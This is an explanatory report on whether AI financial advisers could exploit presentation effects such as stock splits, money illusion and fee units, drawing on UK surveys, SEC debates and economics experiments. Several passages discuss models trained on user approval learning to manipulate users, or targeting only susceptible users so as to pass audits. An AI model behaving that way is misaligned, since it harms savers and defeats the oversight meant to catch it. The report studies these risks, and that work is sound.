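# AI advisers and the exploitation of presentation effects in financial decisions

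## What presentation effects and AI financial advisers are

A presentation effect occurs when the way someone presents a set of facts changes another person's choice, although the facts stay the same. A simple financial example is a stock split, in which a company divides each of its shares into several cheaper ones. Suppose an investor owns one $1,000 share and the company splits it ten for one. The investor now owns ten $100 shares, still worth $1,000 in total. A 5% gain in the company's value would have appeared as $50 on the old share but appears as $5 on each new one. An investor who thinks in dollars per share can easily misread either number, and some investors do trade differently after a split.

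Part of the reason may be what researchers call the nominal price illusion, the belief that a share has more room to grow because its price is low. A split gives no reason to believe this, because ten $100 shares after the split are the same slice of the company, with the same prospects, as one $1,000 share before it.

Inflation causes a similar confusion. A worker whose pay goes up 2% in a year when prices go up 4% has more money but can buy about 2% less. The worker's pay has risen in nominal value, the amount stated in money, but fallen in real value, the amount adjusted for inflation to show what it will buy. Money illusion is the tendency to judge by nominal value when real value is what matters.

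A fund can present its fees in even more ways. If it charges 1% a year on a balance of $50,000, it can state the fee as "1%", as "$500 a year" or, assuming the balance stays level, as "$10,000 over twenty years". A saver might overlook the percentage but notice the $10,000.

Every description in these examples is true. There is also no neutral format, because a fee has to appear in some unit and the writer, increasingly an AI system, has to pick one. An "AI adviser" is any AI system that people consult about money, from a general chatbot such as ChatGPT to a bank's own assistant. Some can also act for their users. Mills (2026), in *The Mills Review*, a study of AI in consumer finance for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), noted that the investment platforms Robinhood and Public already let US customers connect their own AI agents, which can then carry out trading strategies.

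### Exploitation, explanation and error

Steering means moving a user towards a particular option by any means, including presentation. Exploitation is the narrower case of choosing a presentation because it moves the user towards something the system or its operator gains from, whether or not the system intends it.

Suppose a trading app earns money on each purchase, and a user asks its AI adviser about a share that has just split ten for one. The adviser might answer that each share now costs a tenth of what it did and represents a tenth of the old stake, so the split alone is no reason to buy. This honest explanation also relies on presentation and may well change what the user does, but it does so by making the facts easier to compare. If the adviser said that the split had made the company itself cheaper, the statement would be false, and anyone who checked could catch it. If it calculated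 a $5 rise on a $100 share as 0.5% instead of 5%, that would be an innocent error, and such errors would probably favour the app about as often as they hurt it.

Exploitation could look more harmless than either mistake. The adviser might accurately write that the shares "now cost just $100" but add no context, because answers with that wording lead to more purchases.

The word "because" does not require a motive. If a firm tests a thousand wordings and keeps the ones that sell, that selection explains why the remaining wordings are there, even if nobody at the firm thought about share prices and the software has no aims. This also means that a single answer rarely shows whether an adviser is exploiting a presentation effect. If an adviser states fees in percentages for the firm's own funds and in dollars for a competitor's, the difference becomes apparent only when someone compares the two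 answers.

Some cases are hard to classify. A firm with low fees benefits from showing them in dollars, and so do its customers. A reasonable test is whether the firm would have kept the same format if its fees had been high.

### How an adviser comes to steer

ChatGPT and most current AI advisers are built on large language models, which developers create in stages. They first train a model on an enormous quantity of human writing until it is good at predicting what comes next in a text. The model can then continue a document in almost any style, but it does not yet work well as an assistant.

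Human ratings come in after that, in a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback. In its usual form it goes like this:

1. The model produces two or more answers to the same question.
2. People mark which answer they prefer.
3. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences, because people cannot read and rate the millions of answers that training requires.
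4. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring kinds of answer become more likely.

Developers repeat the last step many times. They now combine this with other methods, including ratings by other AI models and practice on problems whose answers a computer can check. They can also collect ratings from ordinary users. A thumbs-up from a user is an approval signal, which a developer can use to train a model or to choose between two versions of it.

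A rating records what someone thought of an answer when they read it. Users rate a suggestion about a retirement fund favorably decades before anyone knows how the fund performed, and quite possibly without having worked out the fee in dollars.

The operator, the company that offers the adviser to the public, can also shape the adviser without retraining the model. It can write instructions that the model receives before every conversation, and decide which products the adviser has access to and in what order they appear. It can also test two versions on different groups of customers and keep whichever does better on sales or on measures of use such as time spent, return visits or trades made.

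An AI adviser could therefore come to steer people through presentation because the model learned to do so from the reward, because the operator ordered it, or because the model picked it up from human text.

A model can learn to exploit presentation effects from its reward without anyone planning it. If raters slightly prefer answers that call a share affordable at "just $100", training will make such answers more common. This is still an inference from how training works, because no published experiment appears to have trained a model on approval or engagement and then measured how it presents prices, units or fees. There are plenty of financial conversations that could be used for such training. When OpenAI added personal finance tools to ChatGPT in May 2026, Quartz (2026) reported that more than 200 million people a month were already asking it financial questions. OpenAI would keep financial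 conversations out of the training data for users who had opted out of model training, which suggests that it may include other users' conversations. This does not show that OpenAI rewards the model for approval of its financial answers.

Mills's most direct concern was that firms could instruct their AI advisers to exploit presentation effects. Firms already use presentation, defaults and deliberate friction to push customers towards particular choices, and Mills argued that AI could let them find out which version works best on each individual and adjust it in real time. An interface might look like neutral help while the firm has tuned it for "engagement, conversion or revenue". The firm could then use it to frame options in ways that encourage a sale, discourage a switch to another provider, or play down what an insurance policy excludes. Mills expected the incentive to vary with who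 owns the interface. A bank's own app has the stronger reason to favour the bank's products, while a platform or comparison service may shape choices through rankings and commercial deals. The review was warning about what firms could do, and did not document an AI adviser that had done it.

An AI adviser can inherit presentation effects from human text without being rewarded for them or instructed to use them. The writing that developers train on includes brokers' advertisements, forum posts that call a $5 share cheap, and decades of articles that compare house prices across years without adjusting for inflation. A model trained to predict such writing is likely to reproduce some of its habits. These habits may steer users, but they are not exploitation if they benefit neither the system nor its operator. Using an inherited phrase can become exploitation later, if the phrase survives because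 it happens to raise user ratings or sales.

### Who asks AI about money

The most detailed figures on use come from the UK, where the consultancy Yonder surveyed 5,026 adults online in April 2026 for the Mills Review. All held an everyday bank account, as 98% of UK adults do, and Yonder set quotas to match UK account holders on age, income-related measures such as housing tenure, and ability to use the internet. Yonder/FCA's *AI Consumer Research* (2026) reports that 67% of respondents used AI for some purpose, but far fewer used it for their finances. Of the 92% who did at least one personal finance task, such as budgeting or reviewing investments, 16% had help from AI, or about 15% of the whole sample. Of the 69% who had shopped for or used a financial product in the past year, 17% had used AI in doing so.

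People used AI more for harder decisions. Mills reported that 20% of people who review their investments used it, compared with 12% of those managing savings and 7% of those dealing with bills and subscriptions. Around a third of the people who had shopped for investments or pensions had used AI while doing so.

Yonder/FCA found that, among people who used AI for a personal finance task, 72% had it summarise, explain or simplify information, 61% had it suggest what they should do, and 24% had uploaded personal data or documents, such as bank statements. Summaries and suggestions matter here because they give an adviser the most freedom over wording.

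Among respondents who had ever used AI, 75% trusted it to explain things clearly, but only 23% trusted it to avoid giving misleading information. Of all respondents, 26% called tools like ChatGPT reliable for financial information or advice, compared with 57% of those who had used AI for personal finance or financial products. Of all respondents, 63% were very or highly concerned that AI would recommend things that benefit companies rather than themselves. One member of a focus group that the FCA ran for the review suspected that some AI systems would "make more money using certain pathways".

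Younger investors seem more at ease with AI. The FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities* drew on a survey, on 24 July 2026, of 666 people in the UK aged 18 to 40 who either held investments or would consider buying some within a year. AI tools were trusted by 56% of them, compared with 47% for television and radio and 29% for social media influencers, and 38% thought it was fine to base an investment decision on AI output alone. The sample is fairly small and excludes young adults with no interest in investing, so its percentages do not apply to the age group as a whole, let alone to the 5,026 adults in Yonder's survey.

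Both surveys found confusion about legal protection. Among the 666 younger investors, 44% wrongly believed that AI-generated financial information is regulated, and 32% wrongly expected compensation if AI advice went wrong. General-purpose chatbots fall outside the FCA's regulation, although a tool built specifically to give financial advice would probably fall within it. In the larger survey, Yonder/FCA asked what a person could do if investment advice from a general-purpose AI tool went wrong. Only 40% of all respondents knew that there is no formal route to redress. Another 21% picked a protection that does not exist, and this figure rose to 41% among people who used AI for personal finance or financial products. In October 2026, Grice reported in *FCA sounds the alarm on rise of unregulated AI financial advice* that the regulator was asking AI providers for clear disclaimers about the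 limits of their models' output.

Many users take precautions. Of the younger investors, 73% knew that AI can give inaccurate information and 86% understood that they should check its sources. In Yonder's survey, 78% of those who had used AI when investing in shares or funds then compared its advice with other information, and 18% said they had followed its suggestion. Such checks will catch a wrong share price or an invented fund. They are less useful against a presentation effect, because a user who looks up the 1% fee or the $100 share price will find that the figure is correct.

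Some people would let AI act for them as well as explain their options. After Yonder showed respondents descriptions of AI services that might soon be available, 20% said they would probably or definitely use one that acted by itself within goals they had set. The FCA equates that to 11 million UK adults. These customers would see fewer product descriptions of any kind, and Mills thought this would make them less likely to notice poor treatment.

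## Four views of the risk and where they disagree

Few people have directly addressed whether AI advisers will exploit presentation effects. Machine learning researchers have written about training on user feedback, regulators about conflicts of interest at brokers, and economists about money illusion. Four views come out of this work. Some people expect advisers trained on users' reactions to learn to exploit these effects, while others expect AI advisers to protect users from them. A third group sees the danger in the commercial aims of whoever runs the adviser. Sceptics think the effects are small, or that existing law already deals with them.

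### Training will find the effects

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that a system trained to maximise a reward has an incentive to influence the source of that reward "by any means possible". If the reward is a thumbs-up from the user, the model can earn it by giving a better answer, but also by flattering the user, leaving out bad news or exploiting a weakness in the user's judgement. The training procedure doesn't record which of these methods earned the thumbs-up.

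This matters only if companies train on such feedback and the feedback is a poor guide to users' interests. Williams and colleagues thought both were likely. Users' ratings cost a company nothing and let it tailor a model to each person, and satisfied users come back more often. But people tend to reward answers that agree with them. They also rate an answer before its long-term effects appear, and often cannot see what the system did or left out.

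Williams and colleagues attributed the manipulation to imperfect feedback rather than to any particular training algorithm, so they expected better algorithms to make it more effective. Manipulation can occur even if most users aren't susceptible, because a model that can tell from the conversation who is susceptible can manipulate those people and behave well with everyone else. The researchers tested these claims on simulated users, in conversations unrelated to investing.

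The argument extends to presentation effects only if the wording of a price or fee moves users' ratings in a consistent direction, though the effect could be tiny. Suppose 52% of users approve of an answer that says shares cost "just $100", and 50% approve of the same answer without "just". Nobody reading the two would guess that one did better, but about 10,000 ratings of each would usually be enough to detect the difference, and a popular chatbot could collect those quickly.

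### AI advisers will protect people

The hopeful view is that AI could help people who manage their money badly on their own. Mills noted that only 9% of UK consumers use traditional financial advice and that £300 billion sits in low-interest accounts. Much of the cause is inertia, as people rarely switch products, partly because comparing them takes effort. An AI agent could watch the market continuously, compare products whenever a contract came up for renewal, and switch its user to a better one within limits the user had set. Mills thought the biggest benefit was that customers would no longer need financial skill or constant attention to get good outcomes.

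Mills also argued that an independent agent, created or chosen by the customer rather than supplied by a firm, could filter out manipulative prompts, control who sees the customer's data, compare options consistently across the market and counteract behavioural biases.

Comparing products on the same terms directly counters many presentation effects. Suppose one fund charges 0.9% a year and another charges $35 a month. On a balance of $50,000, the first costs $450 a year and the second $420. On $30,000, the first is cheaper because its fee falls to $270 while the second still costs $420. Few savers will work this out for every fund they see, but software can, and once both fees are in dollars a year, the format each firm chose hardly matters.

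Mills said independent agents need access to financial data, a secure way to prove whom they act for, and clear rules on who is liable for mistakes. Without these, they might remain "partial, fragmented or unsafe". Firms' systems or other agents might also manipulate them. Academics and consumer groups also warned the review that people who rely on AI for long enough might lose the ability to question it.

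### The operator's aims are the danger

An operator can make an AI adviser exploit its users by telling it what to sell, even if the adviser learns nothing from them. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) begin *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* by arguing that companies have good reason to sell influence over what language models recommend, because the models are expensive to train and run and their use has grown faster than revenue.

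Search engines already do this, but their advertisements are separate from the other results, and users can scroll past them or install a blocker. In a conversation, the same model answers the question, picks which products to mention and decides how to describe them. Users come to see it as impartial, and Salvi and colleagues argued that the influence works through this trust. A model instructed to favour a product could use personal appeals, selective emphasis or anchoring, which means mentioning one figure first so that people judge the next one against it. Salvi and colleagues ran their experiments on e-books and described financial products as an open question.

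Regulators had made a similar argument about brokers. In July 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed rules on "predictive data analytics", its term for AI and other software that firms use to predict or guide what investors do. In the *Statement on Conflicts of Interest Related to Uses of Predictive Data Analytics*, Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chair, argued that a conflict can arise whenever a firm's software optimises for the firm's interests as well as the investor's. As an example, he said that his mother used to dress him in green and his twin brother in red, and he suspected that he now responded less well to green prompts. A finance platform might discover this and show him another colour. Gensler asked whether the platform would do so to improve his investment decisions or to raise revenue.

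A firm needs very little self-interest for this to happen. Suppose it scores each possible answer like this:

score = usefulness to the customer + *w* × expected revenue

where *w* is the weight it puts on revenue. Recommending a clearly worse fund lowers the usefulness, so a small *w* will seldom be enough to make the software do it. But two true statements of the same fee may get the same score for usefulness, and then any *w* above zero settles which one the customer sees.

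The SEC's proposed rule on predictive data analytics would have required firms to identify conflicts of interest and "eliminate or neutralize" those that put the firm ahead of the investor. The campaign group Better Markets argued in *SEC's Predictive Data Analytics Rule Will Help Eliminate Conflicts Of Interest* (2024) that securities firms were already using data on investors' behaviour to design prompts and nudges that keep them trading.

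Mills saw personalised deceptive design as one of the more distinctive risks of AI in consumer finance, because a firm using AI could respond to a customer's immediate circumstances or vulnerabilities more precisely than it could through an ordinary website, and in ways that are harder to detect. On a comparison service, a customer who gets a conversational answer instead of a list may not realise that some providers are missing.

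### The effects are small, or the law already covers them

No single author makes the whole sceptical case. Some economists have questioned how much money illusion matters, but they were not writing about AI. Critics of the SEC's proposal, which the agency withdrew in 2025, questioned whether AI in finance needed new rules but did not discuss nominal prices.

Economists long resisted the idea of money illusion because it conflicts with the assumption that people are rational. Chytilova (2017), in *Money Illusion and Economic Literacy*, quoted James Tobin's remark that a theorist can "commit no greater crime than to assume money illusion". Petersen and Winn (2014), in *Does Money Illusion Matter?*, made the narrower argument that people facing a hard calculation use nominal figures as a shortcut for choosing among options that are equally good in real terms, but do not prefer a high nominal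 payoff to a high real one. They concluded that money illusion itself has "only a second-order effect". If they are right, making the calculation easier should remove much of the problem. Fehr and Tyran (2014), whose earlier experiment Petersen and Winn had built on, replied under the same title that money illusion played an important role in both sets of data.

Sceptics can also argue that people learn. List (2003), in *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?*, concluded that trading experience plays a significant role in eliminating the endowment effect, the tendency to value something more highly because one owns it. This is a different bias, so the finding supports the sceptics only if presentation effects also fade with experience. Chytilova wrote that economists tend to think education can easily deal with money illusion, but was not convinced.

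Broughel and Berlau (2023) argued in *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* that biased investors lose money and leave the market, so those who remain are likely to be more rational. They were writing to the SEC for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. This process offers less protection if an adviser can profit from investors before they leave and new ones keep arriving. Markets can also spread errors. Chytilova pointed out that rational firms may find it profitable to imitate naive ones, in which case a little money illusion among individuals can have a large effect on the economy.

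Broughel and Berlau also argued that regulators can observe what investors choose but can never know their "true preferences", so they cannot prove that a bias has led anyone to choose wrongly. This is a serious objection to judging a single choice, but it is weaker if someone chooses one fund when the fees are shown as percentages and another when the same fees are shown in dollars. An observer can then tell that the format changed the choice, although not which choice was better.

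Personalised steering may also be harder than it sounds. Schulp (2021), of the libertarian Cato Institute, told the SEC in a public comment that there was little solid evidence that trading-app features were driving trading volumes. A feature that motivates one investor might put off another or have no effect, and frequent trading can suit some people. The Cato Institute (2023) added that reaching more investors does not by itself increase the harm to any one of them. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023), in a letter with other trade associations, objected to treating higher engagement as a conflict of interest, because almost anything that made a broker easier to use would then count as one.

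The legal argument is that firms already have duties to their customers. Peirce (2023), in *Through the Looking Glass*, dissented from the proposal as an SEC commissioner. US investment advisers are fiduciaries, so they must put their clients' interests first. Brokers must follow Regulation Best Interest, an SEC rule that governs their recommendations, and the rules of FINRA, the industry's self-regulatory body. Peirce's deeper objection was that the proposal would not let firms deal with a conflict of interest by disclosing it. US securities regulation assumes that informed investors can think for themselves, and Peirce saw the proposal as abandoning that assumption. Peirce also expected compliance costs to make small firms abandon technology that helps their clients. At an SEC event on AI in March 2025, Peirce (2025) was still asking how regulators could avoid overreacting to the worst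 cases of misuse.

Another commissioner, Uyeda (2023), called the proposal "wholly unnecessary" because the SEC had tightened its rules on conflicts in 2019. Uyeda accepted that those rules might not cover some of brokers' dealings with investors, because they are not recommendations, and said the SEC should have limited its proposal to that gap. Presentation effects may often be part of the gap. A message that shares "now cost just $100" is less obviously a recommendation than "buy these shares". The Cato Institute replied that rules against fraud and against false, misleading or unfairly presented information would still apply. It is not obvious that those rules would cover a true statement that uses a flattering unit.

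### Which views fit together

The fears about training and about operators can overlap. A firm can measure success by the number of trades and use training or product tests to select the wording that increases it. But the two problems need different remedies. Salvi and colleagues suggested separating recommendations from commercial objectives, auditing the instructions that operators give to models, and limiting the persuasive techniques that shopping agents may use. These measures would deal with a bank that instructs its adviser to push the bank's own funds. They would do less about a model that had learned to say "just $100" because users liked it, since the operator's instructions would contain nothing suspicious.

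Mills held both the hopeful view and the fear about operators, which are compatible because they apply to different advisers. A customer's own agent might undo what a bank's agent does, but it will usually run on a model that some company has trained, possibly on user approval. If Williams and colleagues are right, an agent could be independent of every bank and still have learned to say what pleases its owner.

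Sceptics can share Mills's hopes, and several of the SEC's critics stressed how much technology had done to bring new people into investing. Their legal argument does not depend on presentation effects being small, because someone could believe that the effects are powerful and that existing duties are enough to control them. Mills came fairly close to this view, finding the UK's overall regulatory framework sound while worrying about general-purpose AI tools outside it. But sceptics cannot easily accept that advisers will cause widespread harm that present rules fail to catch.

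### What would settle the disagreement

The disagreement turns largely on five factual questions.

*Are presentation effects strong and predictable?* If they are small and disappear with experience, the sceptics are right and a model has little to exploit. If they are consistent across people and survive experience, both the fears and the hopes matter more, since there is more to exploit and more to protect people from. Effects may also vary from person to person. Suppose a wording raises purchases by two percentage points among half of a firm's customers and lowers them by two points among the other half. A test on all the customers would find no overall effect. Schulp's point about varied reactions would then be a good reason to doubt that one wording could steer everybody, but a system that could tell the two halves apart could still use the effect on each.

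*Does training on approval or engagement teach models to use presentation effects?* If models learn to do so without instructions, Williams and colleagues' argument extends to finance, and policing operators' instructions will not be enough. If such training does not change how models present prices and fees, the main concern becomes operators' instructions and product tests.

The hopeful view depends more than the others on whether models correct errors about nominal values or repeat them. An agent that reliably adjusts for inflation and converts fees to the same unit would protect its user even from a firm that was trying to mislead, but one that repeats human errors would offer much less protection, however independent it was.

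One disagreement is over how far an adviser can steer people without their noticing. Peirce's case for disclosure assumes that investors who know about a conflict of interest can allow for it. If they can, sceptics have a good answer to the fear about operators. If people follow a biased adviser without noticing the bias, or even after a warning, Salvi and colleagues' case for separating advice from sales becomes much stronger.

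*Do tests and safeguards work?* If comparing an adviser's answers reliably exposes exploitation, regulators may be able to enforce firms' existing duties, as the sceptics want, and customers will be able to identify trustworthy agents. A model that manipulates only susceptible users would be much harder to catch, because it could pass any test in which the tester did not seem susceptible. Such behaviour would support Williams and colleagues' view, and regulators would have to rely more on controlling how companies train their models.

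## How nominal amounts and units sway financial decisions

Research on money illusion helps show whether presentation effects are strong and predictable. Researchers have tested for it with surveys, paid experiments and investors' trading records. In the best-known surveys, reported in *Money Illusion*, Shafir, Diamond and Tversky (1997) asked people at Newark airport, in two New Jersey shopping malls and at Princeton University about pay, house sales and contracts at different rates of inflation. The cases were hypothetical, so respondents lost no money by answering wrongly.

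### Pay rises, houses and contracts

In one case, Ann and Barbara both start work on $30,000 a year. Ann gets a 2% rise after a year without inflation, and Barbara gets a 5% rise after a year of 4% inflation. Ann's new salary of $30,600 buys 2% more than her old one did. Barbara's $31,500 buys what $30,288 would have bought a year earlier ($31,500 ÷ 1.04), just under 1% more than her old salary did. In real terms, Ann is about $300 a year better off than Barbara.

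Three separate groups each answered one question about the pair. In the first group, 71% said Ann was doing better "in economic terms". In the second, 64% said Barbara was happier, and in the third, 65% thought Ann was more likely to leave for another firm. Most people could evidently adjust for inflation when asked about economic terms, but the other two questions didn't prompt them to. Their answers to those questions may not be mistakes, since they were predicting someone else's mood, and people with bigger nominal rises may really be happier.

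Responses to the house-sale question are harder to explain away. In the question, Adam, Ben and Carl each buy a house for $200,000 and sell it a year later, and respondents rank how well each seller did.

| Seller | Change in all prices | Sale price | Worth in year-earlier money | Real result | Ranked best | Ranked worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | −25% | $154,000 | $205,333 | +2.7% | 37% | 53% |
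| Ben | none | $198,000 | $198,000 | −1.0% | 17% | 10% |
| Carl | +25% | $246,000 | $196,800 | −1.6% | 48% | 36% |

More than half of respondents ranked Adam last, although he was the only one to make a real gain. The most popular choice for first place was Carl, who did worst in real terms.

The contract questions come closest to a pure presentation effect, because the options stay the same and only the description changes. Respondents imagine selling computers that now cost $1,000, for delivery in two years. Experts expect overall prices to rise by about 20%, with 10% and 30% equally likely. The seller can fix the price now at $1,200 or take the market price on delivery. In today's money, the fixed price would be worth $1,091 if inflation is 10% and only $923 if it is 30%, although it looks safe because the dollar amount is certain. The market price could be $1,100 or $1,300, worth $1,000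 today in either case.

When the description stressed real terms, 81% chose the market price. In that wording, the seller's real profit would stay about the same under the market-price contract but depend on inflation under the fixed one. When the description stressed nominal terms, contrasting "$1,200 for sure" with an uncertain amount, 59% chose the market price. With a neutral description, 54% did. Among people who imagined buying the computers, the corresponding figures were 64%, 49% and 48%. The neutral wording gave nearly the same results as the nominal one, which suggests that people think in nominal terms unless someone directs them otherwise.

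Purely nominal changes also affected imagined purchases and sales. Respondents imagined that all pay and prices had risen 25%, including the price of an armchair they had planned to buy, which had gone from $400 to $500. The chair was no more expensive in real terms, but 38% said they would now be less likely to buy it, and only 7% said they would be more likely to. For a desk they had planned to sell, with the same price change, 43% said they would be more likely to sell and 15% said they would be less likely to.

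### Why a small bias can matter

Shafir and colleagues proposed that people often view the same transaction in both nominal and real terms, and that the two views interact to produce a judgement biased towards the nominal one. They did not conclude that people ignore inflation.

Stephens and Tyran (2016), in *Money Illusion and Household Finance*, turned this into a formula by giving each person a weight between 0 and 1 for the nominal view. Their version also allows for people disliking losses more than they like equal gains. Without that complication it is:

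perceived gain = *n* × nominal gain + (1 − *n*) × real gain

The value of *n* runs from 0 (no money illusion) to 1 (thinking only in nominal terms). Barbara seems better off than Ann only if *n* exceeds about 0.26. An *n* of 0.09 is enough to make Carl's sale look better than Adam's, because the two nominal results are 46 percentage points apart and the real ones only about 4. Even someone with almost no money illusion can therefore rank the two house sales wrongly. If the formula is right, nominal figures mislead most when inflation is high or the period is long, since both widen the gap between nominal and real amounts.

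It also explains why knowing about inflation may not be enough to prevent bias. Stephens and Tyran noted that nearly 81% of an American survey panel correctly answered a right-or-wrong question on money illusion. When they asked a Danish sample about house sales like Adam's and Carl's, more than 60% showed some bias.

### Replications

Ziano and colleagues replicated the results of the American survey in 2021, according to FORRT's *Money Illusion*, an entry in an online atlas of replications. For the two pay rises, the association between the question people were asked and their answer was 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.26 in the original survey.

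The results from China are more mixed. Mees and Franses (2011), in *Are Chinese Individuals prone to Money Illusion?*, translated the questions and put them to more than 400 people in Beijing. Their results on the pay rises were close to the American ones: 82% said the worker with the 2% rise was better off economically, while 61% thought the other worker was happier. Respondents did much better than the Americans on the house sales, with 64% ranking the seller who did best in real terms first and 70% ranking the one who did worst last. Three-quarters of the sample were undergraduates from university economics departments, which may partly explain this.

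The contract wording made little difference in Beijing. The share of sellers who chose the fixed price was 59% when the description stressed real terms, 53% when it stressed nominal terms and 60% when it was neutral. Each group had only about 70 people, so the survey could have missed a modest effect, but it showed no sign of the large shift seen in the American survey. Mees and Franses thought people might be wary of nominal losses however the contract was described, and that unfamiliarity with inflation-linked contracts might have contributed. Answers to the furniture questions also differed from the American ones, with most Beijing respondents saying that higher prices made them less likely both to buy and to sell.

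Ciganovic, Macchitella and Panaccione later put these questions to six AI models in *Money Illusion in Large Language Models* (2025). The models mostly answered in real terms when the question was purely economic.

### Do incentives and experience remove the error?

Economists naturally object that people who answer hypothetical questions have no reason to think hard, and that those who make the same mistake with their own money should learn to stop.

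Fehr and Tyran (2001), in *Does Money Illusion Matter?*, tested this with students at the University of Zurich, who earned an average of about $28. The students played firms in groups of four. Each firm chose a price from 1 to 30 in every period, and its earnings depended on how that price compared with the average of the other three. After 20 periods, the experimenters cut the game's money supply by two-thirds, which lowered the most profitable average price for all firms from 18 to 6. They announced the change in advance, handed out new earnings tables and let the firms change their prices for free, so fully rational players could have moved to the new prices at once.

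Those tables showed some groups their earnings in real terms. Other groups saw the same earnings multiplied by the other firms' average price, and had to divide by that price to find their real earnings. Ten real points would appear as 180 when the average price was 18, but as 60 when it was 6. A player who didn't divide would think that lower prices made everyone poorer.

In the first period after the change, prices were on average 3.1 units too high in the groups with real tables and 7.1 units too high in those with nominal tables. Prices took two periods to become statistically indistinguishable from the correct level in the real groups, and twelve in the nominal groups. Over the first ten periods, the nominal groups lost 26% of their potential earnings, compared with just under 14% for the real groups.

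Most of this came from how players expected each other to act, not from miscalculation. Fehr and Tyran also had students play against three computers whose responses the students knew in advance, so they did not need to guess what other people would do. Every student with real tables adjusted at once, as did 80% of those with nominal tables, while the rest set their prices too high. This fairly small individual error grew in the groups of humans because players expected others to keep prices high and found it profitable to do the same.

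When Fehr and Tyran ran the game with an increase in the money supply, groups with nominal tables adjusted in only three periods. Higher prices came with higher nominal earnings, so the illusion no longer slowed the adjustment. Noussair, Richter and Tyran found that prices in a laboratory asset market also responded differently to inflationary and deflationary shocks.

This asymmetry matters in the dispute with Petersen and Winn over how much of the slow adjustment came from the difficulty of the task. In a longer working paper, *The Role of Money Illusion in Nominal Price Adjustment* (2012), Petersen and Winn pointed out that players had to find the best of 1,800 payoffs. But difficulty alone would not obviously make lowering prices harder than raising them, and they accepted that a weak form of money illusion, in which nominal figures only break ties, appeared to explain the difference.

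Even if nominal amounts sway only close choices, they leave an adviser room to steer customers, who often have to choose between similar funds or savings accounts. But an adviser probably couldn't use a large nominal figure to sell someone an option that they can see is worse.

Fehr and Tyran, in *Money Illusion and Coordination Failure*, found that money illusion vanished over time when people solved a problem on their own and could learn from experience, but persisted when the result depended on predicting what others would do. In those games, players who saw nominal payoffs settled on an outcome that was worse for everyone than the one reached by players who saw real payoffs.

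Choosing a savings account looks more like the first kind of problem and buying shares more like the second, since a share's price depends on what other people will pay. But even the saver may not get the chance to learn. The students saw their real earnings after every period, while someone saving for retirement chooses a pension only a few times in their life and may wait decades for the result.

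### Investors during inflation

Money illusion can make shares look like a bad investment when inflation rises. Suppose a share will pay a $5 dividend next year, dividends grow 2% a year in real terms and investors want a 7% real return. A standard formula gives a value of $5 ÷ (0.07 − 0.02) = $100. With 4% inflation, investors will want a nominal return of about 11%, but dividends will also grow by about 6% a year, so the share is still worth about $100. An investor who raises the required return but forgets to raise dividend growth will calculate $5 ÷ (0.11 − 0.02), or about $56, and sell.

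Braggion, von Meyerinck and Schaub (2021), in *Inflation and Individual Investors' Behavior*, found this pattern in the records of more than 2,000 clients of a German bank between 1920 and 1924, a period that included the country's hyperinflation. Because prices rose at different rates in different towns, they could compare clients who faced different inflation in the same month. The balance of share purchases over sales was 17 percentage points lower in the tenth of towns with the highest inflation than in the tenth with the lowest. Clients in towns with higher inflation also gave up larger real returns on the shares they sold.

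Braggion and colleagues tested several other explanations, including that people sold shares to buy food, and found little support for them. The effect was weaker among more sophisticated clients, and institutional investors, if anything, bought more shares when local inflation rose. Expertise did seem to protect people, which partly supports the sceptics.

Stephens and Tyran studied money illusion in Denmark in ordinary economic times, matching people's answers about house sales to official records of their wealth. Those with above-average money illusion held 60% of their assets in property and shares, compared with 70% for everyone else, and kept more in bank deposits and bonds. The difference remained after controls for education, income and cognitive ability. Inflation erodes the value of a deposit without reducing its balance, so the owner can easily miss the loss. Stephens and Tyran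 estimated real returns over ten years at 73.3% for the more illusion-prone group and 83.5% for the other. They based these estimates on average returns for each type of asset, not on people's own accounts, and the study cannot show that money illusion caused the difference in holdings.

More recent German evidence is mixed. Schnorpfeil, Weber and Hackethal (2025), in *Inflation and Trading*, surveyed 2,800 customers of a German bank in February 2022, when inflation had reached a 30-year high of 5.3%. If money illusion dominated, these investors should have been too pessimistic about shares. On average they were too optimistic, and most overestimated how well shares had done in past periods of inflation. However, of the theories they were offered about inflation and shares, they agreed least with the one that inflation raises companies' nominal cash flows, an effect that investors with money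 illusion overlook.

The survey was also an experiment. Some customers, chosen at random, learned that German shares had returned only 1% a year in past inflationary periods. This lowered their forecasts for the next year by about one percentage point. Using the bank's trading data, Schnorpfeil and colleagues estimated that a fall of that size cut net purchases of German shares by around 20% of the control group's average over the following months. Learning that inflation was at a 30-year high did not change what customers expected from shares. The response to the 1% figure shows that a few accurate, well-chosen figures can change how people invest real money, though it is not a presentation effect, because the customers learned something new.

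### Percentages, money and time

Like inflation, a change of units can change a number while the facts stay the same. A lender who charges $45 to lend $300 for two weeks can state the cost as $45, 15%, or 390% a year. An adviser can ask an investor to forecast either the price of an $80 share in a year or its return, though $84 and 5% are the same forecast. A payment of $4 a day can also be described as $1,460 a year.

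If people judge by the size of the number, the borrower should find 390% the most alarming and the saver should find $4 a day easier to accept than $1,460 a year. This rule predicts very little about the share forecast, because people would not compare the size of a price ($84) with that of a rate of change (5%). People may also react to the unit itself. For example, a borrower who does not know how annual rates work might ignore the 390% and ask how much cash to bring.

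Shen and Urminsky (2013) noted that earlier findings conflicted on how numbers affect people who don't know the unit well. Research on money illusion had found that they rely too much on the number, such as the face value of an unfamiliar currency, but other research suggested the opposite. The wage, house and price-setting experiments did not vary percentages, forecast questions or payment periods, so applying their results to a fund's fee or a loan's cost is an inference.

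Changing the unit to correct one error can introduce another. A $500 annual fee is easier to notice when quoted as "$10,000 over twenty years" than as "1%", but the $10,000 is a nominal total. With inflation at 3% a year, those payments would be worth about $7,400 in today's money. A firm selling a cheaper fund would have a reason to quote the larger figure.

### Which effects have a predictable direction

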